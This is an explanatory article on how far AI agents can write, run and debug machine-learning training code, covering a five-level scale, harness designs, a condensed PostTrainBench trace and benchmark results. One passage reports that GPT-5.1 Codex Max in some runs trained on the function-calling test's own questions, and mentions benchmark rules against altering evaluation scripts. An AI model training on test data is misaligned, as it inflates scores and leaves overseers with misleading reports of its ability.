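# Can AI agents write and debug machine-learning training code, or only run scripts written for them?

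## What is the difference between running a training script and writing one?

Training code is the program that turns data into a machine-learning model. It loads examples, measures how wrong the model's outputs are, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and saves the result. For most of the field's history, people wrote all of it. AI agents, which are language models equipped to run commands and edit files, now do part of this work. An agent can run a training program that engineers have already written and tested, perhaps after choosing some settings, or it can write the program itself, run it, and fix it when it breaks. Both approaches produce a trained model, and the report of success may read the same.

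### What a training run does

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, its weights, together with a fixed way of combining them with an input to produce an output. Training is a search for good weights. PyTorch's *Optimizing Model Parameters*, a tutorial for a widely used machine-learning library, shows the steps on a small case: a network that learns to recognise items of clothing in images of 28 by 28 pixels. The program takes a batch of 64 images and collects the network's guesses. It computes the loss, a single number for how far the guesses lie from the correct labels. Next it computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Then the optimizer, the part of the program that changes the weights, moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

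$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The program repeats this with the next batch until it has gone through all 60,000 training images, a pass called an epoch. After each epoch, it tests the network on images that the network has not trained on. In the tutorial's run, accuracy on those images rose from 43.1% after the first epoch to 70.3% after the tenth. Longer runs also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that someone can use to resume training or run the model.

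The learning rate, batch size and number of epochs are hyperparameters, which are numbers or options that the training code takes as given. A very small learning rate makes training slow, and a large one can make it erratic. Changing a hyperparameter doesn't change the program's logic.

A language model trains in the same way, except that it guesses the next piece of a text. In *microgpt* (2026), the researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote the whole training procedure for a tiny language model, including the code that computes gradients, in 200 lines of Python without any libraries. "Everything else is just efficiency," he wrote. But those 200 lines would be far too slow for a model of useful size, and most of the engineering in real training code goes into spreading the work over many processors without changing the result.

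Training code can contain silent bugs, which make the model worse without causing an error message. For example, PyTorch by default adds each new gradient to the ones already stored, so the tutorial's code resets them at every step. If a programmer leaves that line out, each update uses the sum of all gradients so far, and the model trains badly, or trains passably but ends up worse than it should. A programmer can make this mistake when writing the loop, but not when running the tutorial's script unchanged.

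### Agents, harnesses and workflows

On its own, a language model only takes in and returns text. It can request a command, but other software, called the harness, has to run it and return the result. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the common definition of an agent as a model plus a harness, but notes that usage varies. Some developers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that executes commands. Others, including the makers of the coding tool Claude Code, use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is more convenient for judging ability because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes, testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. If the harness includes working training scripts, the test covers those too.

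Systems called agents differ in how much control they have over their own steps. *Building effective agents*, published in December 2024 by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, models and tools move "through predefined code paths". In an agent, the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use. Schluntz and Zhang recommended workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps. They warned that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

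Fixed workflows can outperform systems that plan their own steps. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) built both kinds of system for 19 tasks in areas such as finance, medicine and planning, using the same model and tools. The hand-built workflows averaged 0.64 on correctness, compared with 0.56 for the self-directed systems, and cost less than half as much ($0.70 against $1.66 per hundred examples). But the self-directed systems did better on seven tasks, and none of the tasks involved training code, so the results are only a reason not to assume that fixed workflows are worse for training code.

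Whether a system is a workflow or an agent depends on who chooses the next step, not on who wrote the training program. I think it would therefore be a mistake to literally equate "workflow" with running scripts and "agent" with writing them.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) describes an older design in which an outer program asks a model for a complete training script, runs it, returns any error message, and picks which version to develop further. By Anthropic's definition that is a workflow, even though the model writes all the task's training code. Conversely, an agent may be free to plan its own work but have only a finished script to work with. When Brilliantov and colleagues gave models direct access to files and code execution, scores on competition-style tasks rose more than with any other change they tried. Adding imposed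 search strategies or teams of agents brought no significant further gain.

### Five levels of involvement

Several research groups have published scales for this kind of work, most of them based on autonomy. *Data Agents* (2026) borrows its six levels from the standard for self-driving cars. At level 3, agents put together and run tailored data pipelines under human supervision. *AgentX* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, sorts earlier work into pipeline automation, engineering agents that repeatedly modify code, and research agents that must also reason about novelty and evidence.

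In *ZGCM-1*, Jiyan He and colleagues (2026), who used agents while building a language model, defined five levels of AI involvement, from assisting with single steps (L1) to setting its own research objectives (L5). At L2, AI executes workflows that people have designed, and at L4 it plans and iterates on its own towards goals that people set. Nine core contributors rated 11 kinds of task, and the team then agreed on a level for each. They placed experimentation and monitoring at L4. They placed the design of model architectures and of learning algorithms at L2, and no contributor rated either above L3. The report acknowledges that these ratings are the team's opinions of its own workflow.

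An L4 for experimentation, however, leaves open who wrote the training code. The team's agents could launch runs, read the logs, diagnose failures and adjust hyperparameters without human help, and an agent can do all of that with a program it never touches. (On at least one occasion they went further and changed how the training framework read its data.) A scale for code authorship has to track something else, namely how much of the training program people supplied. The following five levels are a working scale for that purpose, with no claim to be a standard:

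1. The agent launches a given script.
2. The agent chooses hyperparameters within a space that people have fixed.
3. The agent edits an existing training file.
4. The agent assembles a pipeline from libraries, with no starter code.
5. The agent builds the core training system.

Levels 1 and 2 are orchestration, and levels 4 and 5 are code authorship. Level 3 covers everything from changing one line to rewriting nearly the whole script, so a result at that level is hard to interpret without seeing the edit.

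### One task at all five levels

Suppose the task is to fine-tune a small language model, that is, to train an existing model further, so that it solves arithmetic word problems. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) lists almost exactly this as a request its tool can serve: take Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, and train it on a collection of school maths problems called gsm8k. The training method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each problem the model writes several answers, and the program gives each a reward $r_i$, say 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

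$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer has an $A_i$ of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same score, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

At level 1, people have already chosen the model, the data, the reward, the number of answers per problem, and the learning rate. The agent decides where and when to run the script, what to do if the job stops, and which checkpoint to hand over. It can give a wrong file path, lack the access token it needs to save the model, set too short a time limit, or report a crashed run as finished. Most of these errors show up quickly in a log.

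At level 2 the agent also picks values, such as the learning rate or the number of answers per problem, so it can now waste a run. Too high a learning rate may wreck the model's existing abilities, and too large a batch may exceed the processor's memory. A subtler error is to try thirty settings and keep whichever scores best on the test problems, because that score will overstate the model's ability. But the script's arithmetic remains correct whatever the agent picks.

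Hugging Face's tool is mostly at this level. It is a "skill", a package of scripts and instructions on which processor suits which size of model, how to log in, and when to use a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the weights. In the post's main walk-through, which uses programming problems instead of arithmetic, the agent proposes a configuration, waits for the user's approval and submits the job, which costs about thirty cents. According to the post, badly formatted data is the most common cause of failed training runs. The agent can also modify the script, so some uses of the tool reach level 3.

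An agent that can edit the training script can introduce silent bugs, which produce no error message. For example, it might rewrite the reward function to extract the final number from each answer. If the new code cuts "1,200" at the comma, correct answers written with commas get no reward, and the model partly learns to stop writing commas. If the code gives credit whenever the right number appears anywhere in the text, the model may learn to list many numbers. In both cases, the run finishes normally and the reward rises. People still supplied the rest of the script, and usually an evaluation that the agent can't change, which gives some chance of catching the mistake.

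At level 4 the agent starts with an empty folder, a base model, a goal and a budget. It has to find or prepare the data, choose a library, write the reward function, connect the parts, save the model and test it. The errors now occur where the parts connect. The program may present problems in one format during training and another during evaluation, so that a good model scores badly. Test problems may get into the training data, so that a poor model scores well. A library's default limit on answer length may cut solutions off before the final number, and the agent may never discover the limit. People have already decided how to generate answers, compute $A_i$ and update the weights, and those decisions are built into the library.

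At level 5 the agent writes those parts too. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks of this kind, in which agents must implement core components and cannot just configure a production-ready system. In its reinforcement-learning task (training by reward, as in GRPO), the agent gets a minimal framework, four processors and 12 hours to train a model to work as a coding agent. It has to write the code that runs the model's commands in a sandbox, returns the results to the model, and uses the rewards to update the weights. It also decides how to divide the processors between generating attempts and learning from them. The arithmetic task would need simpler code, but the agent could make the same errors, such as matching each probability to the neighbouring word or generating answers with an outdated copy of the weights. A program with these errors can still run for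 hours and produce plausible training curves.

The levels describe what people supplied, and a higher level isn't always harder. Writing a new optimizer into an existing file at level 3 may be harder than writing a short level 4 program that combines library calls. Level 5 ranges from something like Karpathy's 200 lines to a system that competes with professional software on the same hardware.

### Debugging is a separate axis

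An agent can repair code it did not write. At level 1, it may read a log, see that the job ran out of memory, and find the faulty line in a script that its human authors thought was finished. An agent can also fail to repair its own code. For example, it might build the whole arithmetic trainer, see that the reward is not rising, and lower the learning rate five times without fixing the real fault, a misaligned probability. A high level on the scale is therefore weak evidence that an agent can repair its own code well, although an agent that writes code by repeatedly running and fixing it will need to be good at this.

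Some repairs also require more understanding of the program than others. The remedies Hugging Face mentions for a failed job include a smaller batch, a bigger processor and a longer time limit. An agent can change these settings without understanding the program. But to correct a reward function that misreads commas, someone must first suspect that the program itself is wrong.

### Why the difference matters

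Two agents might each deliver a model that solves 60% of the arithmetic problems, even though one ran an existing training script and the other wrote its own. The score doesn't show this difference. In the first case, most of the credit belongs to the engineers who wrote the script, found its bugs and chose sensible defaults. A success at level 1 or 2 is real and often all that a user wants, but it gives little reason to expect that the agent could handle a training method for which no script exists yet.

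Zhou and colleagues argue that when a benchmark fixes most of the software, a strong agent can be left with only the hyperparameters of an existing system to tune. In their comparison of benchmarks, they rate freedom of design separately from the need to build core components. They give MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions, full marks for freedom and none for independent implementation, because an agent may choose any approach but can still use components that other people built.

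Using such components does not in itself make the work orchestration, however. Hardly anyone who writes training code works out the gradients by hand; they call a PyTorch function that does it. TRL, a Hugging Face library, automates much more. Its GRPOTrainer is a single class that handles generation, scoring and weight updates, according to the Hugging Face glossary. A program that calls it might be twenty lines long. An agent that wrote those lines from scratch did write a training program, but it left the hardest parts to the library. The difference between running and writing is thus one of degree, and line count is a poor measure of it. A better test is which decisions about what the model learns are in text the agent wrote, and so which of them it could have got wrong. In the twenty-line program, the agent would choose the reward function and the data, while the library would supply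 the formula for $A_i$.

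## How does an agent write, run and repair training code?

An agent writes training code by trial and error. It reads the task, drafts a program, runs it, reads the output, and changes the program. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the generate-execute-feedback loop in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, and most agents built for machine-learning work use some form of it.

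### The loop

In one task studied by Zheng and colleagues, an agent has to clean up scanned pages of text that have stains, wrinkles and faded ink. The agent starts with about a page of prose describing the problem, the folders of noisy and clean images, the answer format and the scoring rule. It writes a complete program that loads the images, trains a model to clean noisy pages, and saves cleaned versions of the test pages. Then it runs the program. If the program crashes, the agent gets an error message and starts debugging. If the program finishes, the agent gets a training log and a score, which it then tries to improve. It repeats this process until time runs out, then submits its best version.

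Stated formally, the goal is to find

$$C^* = \arg\max_{C} M(I, C, D)$$

Here $C$ is the code, and the search covers every program the agent could write. $I$ is the instruction, $D$ is the dataset, and $M$ is the metric, a number for how well the trained model does the task. Higher is better, so for the scanned pages, where the score is an error in pixel brightness, $M$ is the error with its sign flipped. $C^*$ is the program with the highest $M$. No agent can try every program, so in practice it moves from one version to the next:

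$$C_{t+1} \leftarrow \text{Agent}(I, C_t, \text{Execute}(C_t, D))$$

Each new version depends on the instruction, the current version, and the result of running the current version on the data.

The model's weights don't appear in either formula because training happens inside the "execute" step. The agent's search for a good program therefore contains a second search, in which the program looks for good weights by following a gradient. The agent has no gradient to follow, so it reads results and makes informed guesses, each of which takes a full training run to test.

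The agent also usually can't see $M$, because the people who set the task keep the test answers hidden. Instead, the program sets aside part of its training data and computes a validation score on it. The agent uses this score to guide its changes, on the assumption that $M$ will improve too.

### Who chooses the next step

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, described a design that many later systems have built on. Older tools for automating machine learning search a space of settings that people define in advance, which is level 2 on the scale above. AIDE searches over programs instead. Its harness keeps a tree in which every node is a complete Python script with its score, and every branch leads from a script to a revised version. In each round, a fixed rule picks one of three operations:

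1. **Draft.** If the tree has fewer initial scripts than a set number, the model outlines a plan and writes a new script from scratch.
2. **Debug.** Otherwise, if there is a broken script that has not used up its allowance of repairs, the model gets the script and its error log, and tries to fix it without changing the approach.
3. **Improve.** Otherwise, the model usually gets the best working script and makes exactly one change to it, such as switching the optimizer.

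In AIDE, as *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the harness runs the new script, and a language model then reads the output and reports whether the script failed and what it scored. The model that writes the code gets a summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, along with a short preview of the data, which keeps the prompt from growing without limit. This model writes every line of the script, but it does not choose whether to draft, debug or improve, or when to stop.

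Command-line agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have no such rule. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them. The harness runs the model's commands and returns the results, but the model chooses the next step. It can read and edit files, run any shell command and search the web. It can also look at the data before writing anything, test one function on its own, stop a run halfway, or return to an earlier version. Long sessions eventually exceed the amount of text the model can take in, so the harness compresses the older parts, which can lose details.

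Agents that choose their own steps still tend to search in an orderly way. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, gave an agent tools for running experiments, analysing results and editing code, but no fixed order in which to use them. On machine-learning tasks, the agent read the training code, ran short experiments, and decided for itself whether to change a hyperparameter, the architecture or the optimizer. Across the tasks in the study, it rechecked promising gains before relying on them and returned to earlier versions when an approach failed. It also kept a file of lessons from the run so it could still consult them after the harness compressed the session.

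AIDE follows a predefined workflow but lets the model write the code freely, while Hugging Face's fine-tuning skill supplies the script and lets the agent plan. An ordinary hyperparameter sweep fixes both the workflow and the code, and Claude Code in an empty folder leaves both to the agent. A good result from AIDE is therefore evidence that the model can write training code, but little evidence of whether it can manage a project.

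The better design seems to depend on the model. Jiang and colleagues quote 2024 results in which GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of the data-science competitions in MLE-bench when it ran inside AIDE, and in 4.4% inside OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent. By late 2026 the order had reversed for strong models. Brilliantov and colleagues gave GLM 5.2 a single long session with a shell and a few simple tools, and it won medals in 62.5% of a set of 30 competitions. The best specialised harness they tried reached 47.1% with the same model, hardware and time. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, a tree-search harness still did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that models now learn in training much of what the harness used to impose, which seems right to me.

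### One run, step by step

Rank and colleagues published a condensed trace of Claude Opus 4.5 working in Claude Code. The agent had to post-train Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with about 4 billion weights, to do well on HumanEval, a test in which a model completes short Python functions from their descriptions. It had ten hours on one H100, a powerful processor for training models. It had an evaluation script and a timer, but no training code or data.

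**Setup (turns 1–11).** The agent made a to-do list, checked the timer and the processor, and ran the evaluation on 20 problems. The untrained model solved none of them. Up to this point, the agent had only run code that other people had written.

In turns 17–26, the agent searched the web for a dataset of programming exercises and wrote the first draft of `train.py`. The program fine-tunes the model on example solutions and, to save memory, trains only a small add-on to the weights. The instructions prohibited training on the test problems, and the agent had to work out how to comply. It wrote a contamination filter that discards any training example that defines a function with one of more than 70 names taken from HumanEval. This choice affects what the model learns, and the agent could get it wrong without seeing an error message, because a test problem copied under a different function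 name would pass the filter.

Agents in this benchmark generally left the training loop itself to a library, so the program belongs at level 4, not level 5.

**First training run (turns 35–42).** The agent launched its program on 203,178 examples, with two passes through the data and a batch size of 4. The run was 38% complete after 5 hours and 43 minutes, then hit a time limit and stopped. Nothing in the trace suggests that the program was faulty, but the agent had configured the run badly. It needed almost 15 hours, and the whole budget was ten. The progress bar was advancing one step about every two seconds, so the agent could have worked out the total time from a few minutes of output.

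**Second run (turns 43–54).** With 3 hours and 57 minutes left, the agent identified the timeout as the problem. It cut training to one pass over 20,000 examples and doubled the batch size, and the run finished. The agent diagnosed the failure but fixed it by changing settings, which an agent with a predefined script could also have done.

**A missing file (turns 66–80).** The evaluation then failed because the trained model's folder lacked `preprocessor_config.json`. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 handles images as well as text, so the software that loads it needs a file of image settings even for a text-only task. It downloaded the file from the original model's page, and the trained model scored 28.7% on 150 problems. This was ordinary debugging that required some knowledge of Gemma but no change to how the model learned.

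**Last run (turns 87–104).** With 48 minutes left on the timer, the agent configured the program again, running it with 30,000 examples and two passes. The score rose to 37.3%, and the agent copied the model into the submission folder.

The whole job took 104 turns over 9 hours and 20 minutes. The language model cost $4.62, and the processor cost roughly another $25 at the prices Rank and colleagues give.

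The agent wrote a training program from scratch. In the published steps after the first draft, it only changed settings, apart from dealing with the one missing file. The trace omits many turns, so the agent may also have made small code edits that aren't shown. Other runs in the benchmark produced a series of scripts, in some cases from `train.py` up to `train_v10.py`, and the changes between versions were mostly to data preparation, hyperparameters and formatting.

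### Why training code is harder to iterate on

An agent working on training code often gets none of the quick, specific feedback that tests give a programmer working on an ordinary application. The programmer can run those tests in seconds or minutes. Each test passes or fails, and a failure usually points to a line of code or at least a function.

Feedback is slow, especially for programs that work. Ko and colleagues point out that a failing program usually crashes within seconds, whereas a successful one trains to the end. A typing error therefore wastes almost no time, and most of the running time goes to programs that run properly but turn out to be mediocre. A single run in MLE-bench can take up to nine hours, according to Zheng and colleagues. The agent can test on a small sample first to catch crashes, but a change that helps on a small sample may not help on the full data.

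The feedback is also noisy. The two Gemma scores above, 28.7% and 37.3%, correspond to 43 and 56 problems out of 150. If we treat them as independent samples, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally good. The extra data probably helped, but one comparison isn't enough to be sure.

Zheng and colleagues measured this problem on a larger scale by comparing pairs of finished programs for the same task. The program with the better validation score also did better on the hidden test in 72.2% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. When AIDE made small edits to improve a script, the hidden test score rose only about 30% of the time.

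Noise also makes it harder to choose the best attempt. In one experiment by Brilliantov and colleagues, an agent made many independent attempts at each task and submitted the one with the best validation score. On average, the submissions ranked 6.8 percentile points lower than the agent's best attempts.

Finally, a score often doesn't show where the fault is. The error message in the Gemma run included the missing file's name, so the agent knew where to look. A score of 28.7% could mean that the examples were poor, that the learning rate was wrong, that the model gave good answers in a bad format, or that the program computed the loss on the wrong words. AIDE's rule is to make one change at a time, so that any difference in the score should come from that change. But a single change often moves the score by less than the noise does.

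Silent bugs are a further problem for a design like AIDE's, because the harness sends a script for debugging only if the model that reads the output has marked it as broken. A script with a silent bug and a plausible score will normally count as working, so the harness will keep prompting for improvements to it. A command-line agent is at least free to stop and investigate.

### Predicting a result instead of running the program

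An agent could save compute by predicting which programs are worth running. Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models can do this. They collected 895 working programs that AIDE and a related agent had written for 26 tasks, and formed 18,438 pairs from them. For each pair, they gave a model the task, both programs and a written report on the data, and asked it to predict which program would score higher.

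| Method | Picks the better program |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50.0% |
| Choose the more complex program | 50.8% |
| Prediction by GPT-5.1 | 58.8% |
| Prediction by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.5% |
| Run both and compare validation scores | 72.2% |

The better predictor thus got about half the benefit of real runs, in seconds instead of hours. Without the report on the data, when the model had only the task description and the code, accuracy fell to 56.7%. Choosing among five programs was much harder than choosing between two. The model picked the best of the five 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess.

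Zheng and colleagues then built the predictor into AIDE to make ForeAgent. At each improvement step, the model writes ten candidate scripts, the predictor compares them in pairs, and the harness runs only the winner. On five scientific tasks with 12 hours each, ForeAgent beat 73.9% of human competitors on average, against 69.5% for plain AIDE, and it reached its peak in about a sixth of the time.

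I wouldn't read much into the difference in the averages, because about four-fifths of it comes from a single task, spotting cacti in aerial photographs, and on two of the other tasks both systems were already at or near the top. The share of edits that improved the hidden test score is more informative. It was 53% for ForeAgent and 30% for AIDE, although this also varied a lot between runs. Running the two best candidates at each step instead of one lowered the average to 64.2%. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to noise in the validation scores, since more runs give more chances to choose a program that was merely lucky.

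Newer models predict better, at least on a somewhat different problem. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 proposed changes to working programs on eight MLE-bench tasks and asked five models to predict the score after each change. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results ($R^2 = 0.49$), but it underestimated large changes, predicting an improvement of about 1.2 units when the actual improvement was 2. Its reliability depended heavily on the task, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such predictions can help an agent decide what to run first but can't yet replace the runs.

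Knowledge of earlier experiments may matter as much as the choice of model. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on records of more than 2,600 experiments. It found that giving a model research knowledge could improve its ranking of proposed changes more than switching models or allowing more reasoning.

Debugging needs an error message, so a predicted score is of little use for it. Ko and colleagues therefore trained a small model, with 4 billion weights, on about 497,000 logged runs to predict everything a program will print, including error messages and the training log. Its prediction matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best general-purpose model they tried, which was much larger. The new programs were for tasks already seen in training, so these figures don't measure how well the method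 would work on an unfamiliar task.

Their harness acts on a prediction only when the predictor's confidence is high, and otherwise runs the program. It also runs any program with a new best predicted score, because the final submission must be based on a real result. However, it never runs a program if the predictor predicts a timeout. One correct timeout prediction would have saved Opus 4.5 nearly six of its ten hours.

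## Can agents build a training pipeline from scratch?

The Gemma run above was one of 28 assignments in PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues described in a March 2026 paper. In each assignment, an agent has to turn a raw language model into a useful one, with no training code to start from. In early 2026, the better agents could build a pipeline that ran from end to end, but most of the models they produced were poor. By November, the best agents' models came close to professionally trained ones on most of the same tests. On a separate benchmark that demands more of the training system itself, one agent matched or beat expert recipes on all three training tasks.

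### Ten hours, one processor and no starter code

A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions or answer in a set format. PostTrainBench uses four base models with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Rank and colleagues paired each model with seven tests, which cover school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science (GPQA), short programs (HumanEval), creative writing (ArenaHard), health advice (HealthBench) and function calling (BFCL), in which the model must turn a plain-language request into an exact command for another program.

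The agent gets ten hours on one H100, internet access, and a script that runs the target test. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, it gets no starter code, predefined strategy or human interaction. The task is therefore at level 4 on the scale above. The agent may not train on the test's own questions, alter the evaluation script, or fine-tune or submit any model other than the assigned one. Another AI agent checks the code afterwards, and a run that broke the rules gets the untrained model's score. Rank and colleagues also fixed the prompt format for the test questions, so that an agent has to raise the score by changing the model's weights rather than by writing a better prompt.

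The overall score first averages each test over the four base models. It then combines the seven averages $s_i$ with these weights:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}, \qquad S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the untrained models' score on test $i$, and $s_i^{\text{official}}$ is the score of the official versions, which the models' own developers trained to follow instructions. The official versions gain 83.5 points over the base models on function calling but only 27.5 on AIME, so a point on AIME counts about three times as much as a point on function calling. Closing the whole gap on any one test is worth 6.2 points, so the score can also be read as the average share of the gap that an agent closed.

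### The scores in March 2026

| Method | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, untrained | 7.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 22% |
| Base models with few-shot prompting | 18.1 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| Official instruction-tuned models | 51.1 | 100% |

The three Claude models in the table, all running in Claude Code, were released within about six months of each other, so progress was fast. Opus 4.6 ranked first, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.6) and GPT-5.2 (21.4). GLM 4.7, Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2 Thinking ranked last, scoring no better than the untrained models. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended within three hours without producing valid weights.

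Few-shot prompting puts some solved examples in front of each question and requires no training. Opus 4.6, after hours on a powerful processor, beat few-shot prompting by five points overall, but only because of function calling, where examples in the prompt hardly helped. The other six tests together contributed 17.5 points to Opus 4.6's score and 18.0 to the few-shot score.

The science questions also overstate the agents' progress. GPQA is multiple choice, and guessing gets 25%. The base models got only 8.5% because they often failed to answer in the required format. Opus 4.6 raised this to 25.5%, which accounts for about a quarter of its total gain, but a model could reach that level by learning the format and then guessing. Rank and colleagues expected such gains. They thought an agent could fairly easily reach a score of about 30 by teaching the base models to follow instructions and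 format their answers, and that going much further would need harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or training on a more capable model's outputs.

Results also varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on function calling with a standard deviation of 40.8 points, so some runs must have scored very high while others gained little.

Lack of time wasn't the main problem for most agents. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three hours, and Opus 4.5's results levelled off at about five hours. When Rank and colleagues tried a limit of 20 hours, agents often finished in less than ten. But within each harness, longer runs tended to score higher, so some agents probably stopped too early.

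### Beating the official models on one test

In March, agents already beat the official models in three cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. An agent trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91% on the same test, compared with 84% for the official model, which Hugging Face had trained for tool use. On GPQA, an agent got Gemma to 33%, compared with 31% for the official version, but that difference is only about nine of 448 questions, too small to mean much.

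The function-calling leads are larger, but Google and the agent had different goals. Google needed a model that could chat, reason, write code, work in many languages and behave safely. The agent's model only had to do well on one test, even if it got worse at everything else. Rank and colleagues scored each model only on its target test, so they didn't measure what the specialised models lost. The agent could also run the evaluation script repeatedly to see which version scored best. (In other runs, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on BFCL's test questions, apparently because the dataset's publisher had labelled them as training data.) The agent had only ten hours, though, while official post-training can take thousands of processor-hours and a team of experts.

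Epoch AI describes the combined score as a measure of broad post-training competence. That is a reasonable description of the agents, which have to handle 28 different jobs, but not of the models they produce, each of which is specialized.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

PostTrainBench has since moved to version 1.2, which drops the function-calling test, where agents had gained most. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists published scores for Qwen3-4B, one of the base models. The table shows a selection of these scores, using the best harness for each agent.

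| Agent or model | Overall | AIME | GPQA | GSM8K | HealthBench | HumanEval | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 15.5 | 3.3 | 13.4 | 41.9 | 13.4 | 36.6 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 36.6 | 14.4 | 28.9 | 83.7 | 23.6 | 79.3 | 38.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.0 | 20.2 | 34.3 | 86.8 | 20.1 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.8 | 21.0 | 26.5 | 67.9 | 57.3 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.9 | 16.3 | 36.0 | 91.7 | 45.6 | 86.3 | 71.0 |
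| GPT-6 Astra | 50.8 | 21.0 | 38.4 | 92.5 | 43.1 | 84.5 | 89.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.7 | 25.3 | 37.5 | 91.0 | 53.9 | 81.1 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, official | 61.2 | 53.3 | 44.6 | 93.8 | 52.7 | 77.4 | 86.8 |

In November, Fable 5.1 closed about 83% of the gap between the untrained and the official model. In March, Opus 4.6 closed 27% on the same six tests. The progress is large, but part of the difference may come from Qwen3-4B being easier to improve, because the November figure covers only that model while the March figure covers all four base models. Every agent in the table scored higher than few-shot prompting of the untrained Qwen3-4B, which would score about 31 when the March measurements are reweighted for version 1.2.

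Fable 5.1's model also beat the official one on writing, HumanEval and, narrowly, HealthBench. It still trails by 7.5 weighted points overall, and 6.9 of those come from AIME, a competition mathematics benchmark. The agents have thus caught up where a few hours of training on well-chosen examples are enough, but they are still far behind on AIME, where a small model has to reason correctly through many steps.

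### Training an agent to train models

GLM-5.3 was well behind the leaders, and Zheng, Ye and colleagues tried to improve it by showing it examples of training projects. They had agents do post-training jobs in seven areas, including mathematics, code and tool use, and kept 350 runs that both obeyed the rules and closed more than half the gap to the official model. A language model then picked out individual decisions in these runs, such as which dataset to use or how to respond to a bad score, and judged the reasoning, choice and execution of each.

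About 38% of the recorded decisions concerned evaluation and diagnosis, and 27% concerned data preparation. The rest included decisions about the training method, writing and repairing code, and packaging the final model. Even in these successful runs, the annotators judged 7.6% of the decisions faulty. The share was higher for attempts to make the code more efficient (16.9%) and for choices of data source (12.8%).

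Zheng, Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on the records. Training on everything the agents had written raised its score from 36.6 to 45.6. When they kept the faulty decisions in the text but did not train the model to imitate them, it scored 48.2, slightly above Opus 5.5. The biggest gain was on HealthBench, from 23.6 to 50.2. The records included some material related to HumanEval, but that test contributed only about half a point to the overall gain.

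Such a large gain from 350 examples suggests that GLM-5.3 could already do most of the individual steps but often chose the wrong ones. But the practice runs closely resembled the benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of training work.

Smaller models can fail earlier. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, report that Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, completed at least one training run in only 10 of PostTrainBench's 28 assignments and improved on the starting model in only one. But a larger open model, with 35 billion weights, overtook GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the benchmark after Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it on records of training projects.

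### Problems from machine-learning papers

PostTrainBench covers only the fine-tuning of language models, and there are plenty of examples of that online. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) includes 20 problems from 17 machine-learning papers, ranging from the properties of molecules to time-series forecasting. The agents got the data, a description and the scoring code, but no baseline program, and had 24 hours on one H200 processor. Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and harness, and ran each at least ten times per problem.

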